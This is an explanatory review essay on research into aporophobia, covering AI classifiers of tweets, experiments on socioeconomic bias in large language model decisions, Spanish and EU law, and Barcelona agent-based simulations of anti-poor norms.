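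Curto and colleagues think this may be good enough to track large changes in attitudes, for instance after a war or a new policy. But the best classifier labelled more than half of the tweets in the "none" category as direct or reported aporophobia. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 ordinary tweets about the poor belong in one of the two aporophobic categories. A classifier that mislabels half of the other 950 would produce 475 false alarms and at most 50 correct detections. Ordinary tweets may be easier to classify than those from the 15 topics, and a large change in attitudes would still be visible if the number of false alarms stayed constant. But that number could change when people start discussing different topics, which could be mistaken for a change in attitudes to the poor.

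### Decisions by large language models

Newer AI models have surpassed the ones in these studies. Word2Vec and GloVe give "poor" one list of numbers for all its meanings, whereas large language models represent the word differently in "poor people" and "poor results". Large language models also make recommendations, so researchers can test their decisions as well as their associations. Researchers usually describe the same person twice, changing only a detail about money or status, and check whether the model's answer changes. In several recent experiments, the answer was more favourable when the person was described as poorer.

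Gandhi and Balas (2026), in *Social Status and Clinical Resource Allocation by a Large Language Model*, had a GPT-5 model choose 30,618 times which of two patients should receive a resource, such as an early specialist appointment or a place on a social worker's caseload. The instructions said that both patients had the same clinical need, prognosis and expected benefit, while eight other attributes varied, including race, occupation and donations to the hospital. If occupation made no difference, the model would choose a patient over an otherwise identical one in hourly paid work half the time. It chose high-status professionals, such as bankers and surgeons, 19.5 percentage points less often than that, and unemployed patients 2.6 points less often.

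The small penalty for unemployment resembles the Australian finding that people judge the unemployed more harshly than the working poor, but it is much smaller than the penalty for high status. Gandhi and Balas tested one model on one day. They point out that it had to choose, with no option to toss a coin or ask a doctor, so irrelevant details could work as tiebreakers and the experiment probably exaggerates their effect.

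In a second medical test, *Socioeconomic Inference in LLM Medical Triage* (Wong, 2026) gave three models the same description of a two-week headache with blurred vision, plus a sentence about the patient's circumstances, without making them choose between patients. Gemini 3.5 Flash sent 73% of patients in public housing to the emergency room, but only 23% of those in one of the city's nicer postcodes. Claude Sonnet 4.6 sent every uninsured patient, compared with 63% of those with private insurance through a job in finance. GPT-5.4-mini's rates varied less, from 87% to 100%, and the lowest was for a patient with two jobs and no insurance, so its answers do not clearly favour the poor.

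Gemini's advice also changed when the only clue to income was an American ZIP code. It recommended the emergency room 11.4 percentage points more often for patients from low-income areas than for those from high-income areas, and none of its 2,100 explanations mentioned income or location. Wong suggests that Gemini's advice reflects an assumption that poorer patients can't get a follow-up appointment, which is often true in the United States. But these symptoms need urgent attention in anyone, so the richer patients received worse advice. The experiment covers a single set of symptoms, and its first part collected 30 answers for each model and description.

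Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2025) found a similar result for university admissions in *'Rich Dad, Poor Lad'*. They used 30,000 invented applicant profiles and asked four small open models to admit or reject applicants to 60 American colleges. One model rejected almost everyone. In the other three, with academic performance held constant, applicants who qualified for a low-income fee waiver had between 1.9 and 5.9 times the odds of admission when the instructions gave no exact acceptance rate. But the same models also slightly favoured applicants from richer neighbourhoods and private schools, which are weaker signs of wealth.

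An older and much larger medical study, *Socio-Demographic Biases in Medical Decision-Making by Large Language Models* (Omar, Soffer and colleagues, 2025), found some harm to poorer patients. Models recommended CT and MRI scans more often for high-income patients, and more often advised no further tests for low-income ones. The study tested nine models on 1,000 emergency cases, each in 32 versions with different social details, according to a summary in *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*. However, the models recommended urgent care, invasive procedures and mental health assessments more often for homeless patients. Whether poor patients benefit therefore depends on the type of decision as well as the model.

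These results are compatible with Curto's premise about text, because a model can learn contemptuous associations from its training data and still favour poor applicants. Its developers may have later trained it to avoid discrimination, though none of these experiments identifies the cause. But the results show that researchers can't infer from an association between "poor" and "inferior" that a model will decide against poor people. Favourable treatment can also rest on a stereotype, as when a model assumes from a ZIP code that a patient has no regular doctor. In Curto's terms, that assumption may be a prejudice, but referring the patient to the emergency room is not exclusion. None of these four experiments tested lending, renting or hiring decisions, where exclusion would do poor people the most obvious harm.

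## What Curto's argument implies for law and poverty policy

If an AI system refuses someone a flat because they are poor, the refusal is unlawful in some countries and lawful in others. Kiritchenko and colleagues claim more generally that socioeconomic status does not define a protected group in law, but the official texts only partly support this.

### Poverty in equality law

Article 21 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights prohibits discrimination on grounds that include social origin, property and birth. But the Charter binds only EU institutions, and member states when they apply EU law. The directives that apply to private employers, shops and landlords cover only racial or ethnic origin, sex and, at work only, religion or belief, disability, age and sexual orientation. None covers poverty. In their 2025 paper, Curto and colleagues cite a 1966 United Nations covenant for protected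 grounds such as "national or social origin", and the next ground on the covenant's list is property.

Spain goes further with the Boletín Oficial del Estado's *Ley 15/2022, de 12 de julio, integral para la igualdad de trato* (2022), which names socioeconomic situation as a prohibited ground of discrimination. Its preamble cites Article 14 of the constitution, which lists birth, race, sex, religion and opinion, then prohibits discrimination on any other personal or social circumstance. The law, which came into force a year before the 2023 audit, applies to private parties as well as the state and covers artificial intelligence. It allows differences in treatment that rest on reasonable and objective criteria and serve a legitimate purpose, so lenders and welfare offices may still consider income.

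The claim that poverty is not a protected ground is true of the EU directives but not of Spain. In *Banning discrimination on grounds of socioeconomic disadvantage* (2022), Olivier De Schutter, as UN Special Rapporteur on extreme poverty, treated the lack of protection elsewhere as a reason for reform and urged states to outlaw such discrimination as part of the fight against poverty. The word "disadvantage" is useful because a ban on discrimination by socioeconomic *status* could also let rich people challenge policies that favour the poor.

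### Hate crimes and automated decisions

Kiritchenko and colleagues say Spain was the first country to make aporophobia a distinct aggravating ground for hate crimes, in article 22.4 of its Criminal Code. Organic Law 8/2021 added the word to the article and, as Rodríguez Ramos (2022) explains, made aporophobia, age and social exclusion relevant in criminal law. She considers adding aporophobia necessary because poor people are the least protected group in society, but she is less sure about some of the other changes.

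The current wording comes from *Ley Orgánica 6/2022, de 12 de julio, complementaria de la Ley 15/2022*, published in the Boletín Oficial del Estado in July 2022. Under it, the ground applies even if the offender wrongly believed the victim was poor. The same amendment names aporophobia in article 510, which punishes public incitement to hatred with one to four years in prison and a fine.

An aggravating ground increases the sentence for something that is already a crime, such as an assault on a man sleeping in a doorway. Refusing a loan is not normally a crime, so there is no sentence to increase. The ground also depends on the offender's motive, and a credit-scoring model has no motive.

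The 2021 amendment also added aporophobia to article 314, on serious discrimination in employment, and to articles 511 and 512, on refusing people services to which they are entitled. Tapia Ballesteros (2023) criticises the habit of treating these anti-discrimination offences as a kind of hate crime. The three articles cover decisions more like those AI systems make, but a prosecutor would still need to show that a person discriminated, which is hard when a company has bought a scoring model and never checked how it treats poor applicants.

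Curto and her co-authors reasonably cite the hate-crime provision as a sign that institutions are beginning to recognise aporophobia, but the equality law is more useful to someone whom an algorithm has turned down. It also covers indirect discrimination, in which an apparently neutral rule puts one group at a particular disadvantage. The lender in the earlier loan example might therefore have to justify approving a smaller share of the poor applicants who would repay.

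### The EU AI Act

Article 5 of the EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, bans AI systems that exploit a person's vulnerability due to age, disability or a "specific social or economic situation" to distort their behaviour in a way likely to cause significant harm. The ban could cover an app that detects when its users have run out of money and pressures them into ruinous loans, but it would not cover a model that refuses poor people a loan, because that model doesn't distort their behaviour.

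The same article bans social scoring when a system rates people by their social behaviour or personal characteristics and the score leads to bad treatment that is disproportionate or unrelated to the context the data came from. A landlord who rejects tenants because of a score built from their shopping habits might break this rule, but a bank that uses repayment history to assess a loan would not. Both bans have applied since 2 February 2025.

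The Act regulates AI systems for credit and public benefits instead of banning them. It classes as high-risk most systems that assess people's creditworthiness, and those that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for assistance. In *Social Protection Rights in the Age of Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Frota (2026) attributes the rule on benefits to the effect of these decisions on people's livelihoods, claimants' dependence on the authority, and the difficulty of contesting the result.

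The EU's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to examine their data for biases that could harm fundamental rights or lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits. There is a good argument that this duty includes bias against the poor, because the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights lists property as a prohibited ground of discrimination, but the Act does not spell that out. A developer who checks only the grounds in the equality directives would miss bias against the poor. The duty was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing it for systems of this kind, to 2 December 2027 at the latest.

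Two cases that Frota describes show how much the outcome can depend on which law is used. The Dutch government's SyRI system combined up to 17 government databases to give residents of low-income neighbourhoods a fraud-risk score, without telling them. A Dutch court ruled against it in 2020 under the right to private life, partly because the government had used it mainly in poor areas. The residents therefore won without a law making poverty a protected ground.

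In Serbia, a register introduced in 2022 led to an estimated 22,000 to 27,000 people losing their benefits, often through errors such as counting a donation for a funeral as income. The EU's AI Act does not apply in Serbia, and it might not help if it did, because it excludes software that only carries out rules written by people, even though a simple rule applied to bad data can do as much harm as a learned model.

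### Counter-speech and an aporophobia index

Outside the law, Curto and her co-authors want to change what people believe about the poor. Kiritchenko and colleagues write that platforms can't simply ban aporophobia from public view, and propose public awareness and counter-speech (answering hostile posts). The 2025 paper adds that platforms could remove severe posts and answer milder ones, while posts that report discrimination by police or politicians call for remedies outside social media.

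The team has not tested counter-speech against aporophobia. The closest evidence is a 2021 field experiment in which Dominik Hangartner and colleagues replied to 1,350 Twitter users who had posted xenophobic messages. Replies that appealed to empathy with the people under attack led users to post slightly fewer such messages, while humour and warnings had no consistent effect. Appeals to empathy might have a similarly small effect on aporophobic messages.

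Curto and colleagues warn that a reply such as "most poor people aren't violent" can reinforce the stereotype it denies, because it repeats the association between poverty and violence. This is a problem for their proposal, since a denial is the most natural reply to a stereotype. A reply about low wages or the cost of rent would avoid repeating that association.

The team's second proposal is an aporophobia index, which Flavio Comim and two co-authors put forward in 2020. Kiritchenko and colleagues would build it from social media posts and update it regularly for each region, so that governments and charities could compare it with figures on poverty and inequality. In a 2024 talk, *Using AI bias for good*, Curto presented a global index of this kind as a research aim and argued that bias found online can help researchers measure the shared beliefs that influence social policy.

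Such an index would have little data from the places where most poor people live. Of the 712 million people below the World Bank's poverty line of $2.15 a day, about 411 million are in sub-Saharan Africa. But Africa, South Asia and Oceania together produced only about 1% of the tweets the team collected, and more than 62% came from users the team could not place in any of its five regions. The best classifier was also more accurate for some regions than for others, with F1 scores from 61% for Europe to 68% for Oceania, so it could account for part of any difference between regions. Regular updates have also become harder, because Twitter put its data behind a paywall after the team collected its tweets.

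Posts that defend the poor would also distort the index by raising it, as they raise the crime-poverty score. This is because Kiritchenko and colleagues want the index to include aporophobia that users report or confront, as well as what they express. Publishing separate figures for hostile posts and for posts that criticise hostility would solve this problem. The researchers also suggest surveys and a psychological test of implicit attitudes, which would reach people who never post about the poor.

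### Blame and support for aid

Curto's policy argument begins with the claim that voters are less willing to help poor people whom they blame for their poverty. Her papers cite earlier work for this claim and do not test it, but research on deservingness supports it well.

In *Crowding Out Culture* (2014), Lene Aarøe and Michael Bang Petersen asked Americans and Danes about a man on welfare. Some respondents read that he had always worked until he was injured and was keen to return to work. Others read that he was healthy, had never had a regular job and did not want one. In both countries, people were much more willing to restrict benefits for the second man. Americans and Danes differed clearly when they knew nothing else about him, but one or two sentences suggesting whether he was to blame nearly removed that difference, even though the two countries have very different welfare states.

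The experiment supports the claim about blame better than it supports the concept of aporophobia. Respondents were generous to the injured man although he too was on welfare. Like the Australian research that Haslam cites, this counts against an aversion to poor people as such. In Dutch survey research, the sociologist Wim van Oorschot found that people also consider need, gratitude, shared identity and what a person has given or may give back. The last of these is Cortina's reciprocity, so her explanation covers only part of what people consider.

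Correcting people's beliefs may not be enough to change their policy views. Curto's claim that Americans overestimate social mobility draws partly on a survey by Alberto Alesina, Stefanie Stantcheva and Edoardo Teso (2018), who also ran an experiment in the United States and four European countries. They showed a random half of respondents pessimistic information about poor children's chances of moving up. Respondents on both the left and the right became more pessimistic, but only those on the left became more favourable to redistribution. Many on the right didn't trust the government to solve the problem. A campaign against the myth of equal opportunity could therefore change people's beliefs without winning over the voters who oppose aid.

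### The Barcelona simulation

The remaining steps, from public opinion to law and from law to poverty, are harder to study. In *An Agent-Based Model for Poverty and Discrimination Policy-Making*, Montes, Curto and colleagues (2022) wrote that they knew of no study unequivocally showing that aporophobia hinders poverty reduction. They designed a simulation to test whether it does, and *Can Poverty Be Reduced by Acting on Discrimination?* (Aguilera, Montes, Curto and colleagues, 2024) reported the first results.

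In an agent-based model, many artificial individuals act by set rules, and researchers observe the overall outcome. This one has 100 agents on a grid of 10 by 10 squares. The team drew their ages, incomes, rents and other attributes from statistics for four districts of Barcelona. Each run lasts 2,880 steps, equivalent to four months. Employed agents have to go to work and everyone has to sleep at night, but from 5 pm the agents choose what to do. An agent gives each available action a score:

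score = sum over all needs of (expected satisfaction × urgency × importance)

The needs include food, shelter and friendship. The urgency of each need is 1 minus its current level of satisfaction. An agent whose satisfaction with food has fallen to 0.2 needs food with an urgency of 0.8, and will probably buy groceries if it can pay for them.

The team then added six legal rules, or norms, and labelled each one aporophobic or not with help from charities that specialise in poverty and homelessness. They measured inequality in wealth (income minus spending) with the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0 (everyone has the same) to 1 (one person has everything). The last column shows each norm's effect on its own, compared with a simulation without norms.

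| Norm | Label | Rule in the model | Change in Gini |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Unemployment benefit | Not aporophobic | Unemployed agents receive €700 a month | Decrease |
| 2. Minimum income | Not aporophobic | Agents with no wealth receive €735 a month | About +3.5% |
| 3. Housing | Not aporophobic | Homeless agents receive a home after a month | About +3.5% |
| 4. Fines | Aporophobic | Agents who sleep on the street or steal food pay €500 | About +3.5% |
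| 5. Prison | Aporophobic | Agents who cannot pay the fine go to prison | +18.3% |
| 6. Eviction | Aporophobic | Agents with no wealth lose their home after a month | +4.7% |

The team ran all 64 combinations of the six norms ten times each. The three aporophobic norms together raised the Gini coefficient by 20.8%, and the other three together lowered it by 18.8%. Aguilera and colleagues conclude that the simulation provides evidence that aporophobia and inequality are related, and that governments should reduce discrimination in their laws as well as redistribute wealth.

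### What the simulation can establish

Much of this result follows from how the model is built. Some of its norms take €500 from agents who sleep on the street, imprison those who can't pay and evict those who have run out of money, while the other three give poor agents money or a home. In a simulation, rules that take from the poor will tend to produce more inequality than rules that give to them, whether or not prejudice is involved. To separate the effects of discrimination from those of redistribution, the team could compare rules that cost poor agents the same amount but differ in whom they target, such as a fine for sleeping on a bench and an equal fine for dropping litter.

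The labels also predict the effects of single norms badly. Minimum income and housing, both labelled non-aporophobic, raised inequality slightly when applied alone, by about as much as fines did. The increases are so small that chance could explain some of them. The reported results imply a Gini coefficient of about 0.50 without norms, so a rise of 3.5% is less than 0.02. The team reports a standard deviation of about 0.02 for its most extreme results.

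Most of the difference between the two sets seems to come from two norms, prison and unemployment benefit. Prison alone raised inequality by nearly as much as all three aporophobic norms together. Unemployment benefit, the only norm that lowered inequality on its own, reduced the share of bankrupt agents from 24% to 8%, and adding minimum income and housing reduced it only to 7%. The highest Gini coefficient, 0.600, came from combining minimum income and housing with the three aporophobic norms, so without unemployment benefit, the two other forms of help did not offset the punishments.

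The result for minimum income is odd, because slightly more agents ended up bankrupt (26.6%) when those with no money received a monthly payment than when there were no norms at all. Aguilera and colleagues attribute the policy's weak effect to its reaching all agents equally, but under the rule in their table, only agents without wealth receive the payment. Agents may spend the money before the simulation ends. Until the team explains this result, a government should not use the model to judge a minimum income.

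The choice of districts is another weakness. Sarrià-Sant Gervasi, Gràcia, Les Corts and Eixample are among the better-off parts of Barcelona. According to a later proposal, *Agent-based Modeling meets the Capability Approach for Human Development* (Aguilera, Osman and Curto, 2025), most of the city's homeless people are in the Raval, which is outside these four districts.

More importantly for Curto's argument, the model leaves out public opinion. Its agents hold no prejudices and can't vote or influence the law in any other way. Montes and colleagues explain that they found no established body of psychological research on bias against the poor from which to model individual prejudice, so they used laws as a proxy for it. The simulation can therefore help show how laws affect wealth, but it can't show that contempt for the poor produces those laws or that less contempt would change them.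 The model assumes this link, for which evidence was already missing.

Aguilera and colleagues call their work a proof of concept. They acknowledge that inequality is not the same as poverty, that their agents don't fully represent the real population, and that they need to test more policies, for example on education. They also assume that everyone knows the rules and that the authorities apply them perfectly. But many people never claim benefits they're entitled to, and the police don't fine everyone who sleeps on a bench.

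### Later simulations

The 2025 proposal replaces the Gini coefficient with the capability approach of Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum, which judges policies by what people can do and be. It still describes legal norms as possible proxies for institutional discrimination.

The first results from this approach concern a policy under discussion in Barcelona. Homeless people must be registered as residents to see a primary care doctor, and many are not, partly because they distrust the social workers who would register them. In *Agents Trusting Agents?*, Aguilera, Curto and colleagues (2025) simulated the city with and without this requirement, using 8 or 16 homeless agents and 15 social workers. Without the requirement, more agents ended up healthy. Public spending was also lower, because in the model a visit to the doctor costs €30 and a hospital admission costs €1,000.

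This question is more useful than the one in 2024 because it concerns a single rule that the city could change. But the simulation's design again largely determines the answer. An agent's health falls at every step without care, and a sufficiently sick agent goes to hospital, so a rule that delays care is bound to cost more. The finding about trust is weaker still, because the team lacked real data and estimated the effect of trust from artificial records it had generated of how agents respond to social workers. The team plans to use richer data, hundreds of agents and repeated runs with different random starting conditions.

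In July 2026 the Arrels foundation, which helped select the norms for the 2024 simulation, was again calling for the urgent approval of a homelessness law. Nearly 2,000 people were sleeping on Barcelona's streets that month, 43% more than in 2023, according to Ara's *Homelessness grows and spreads through Barcelona* (2026).
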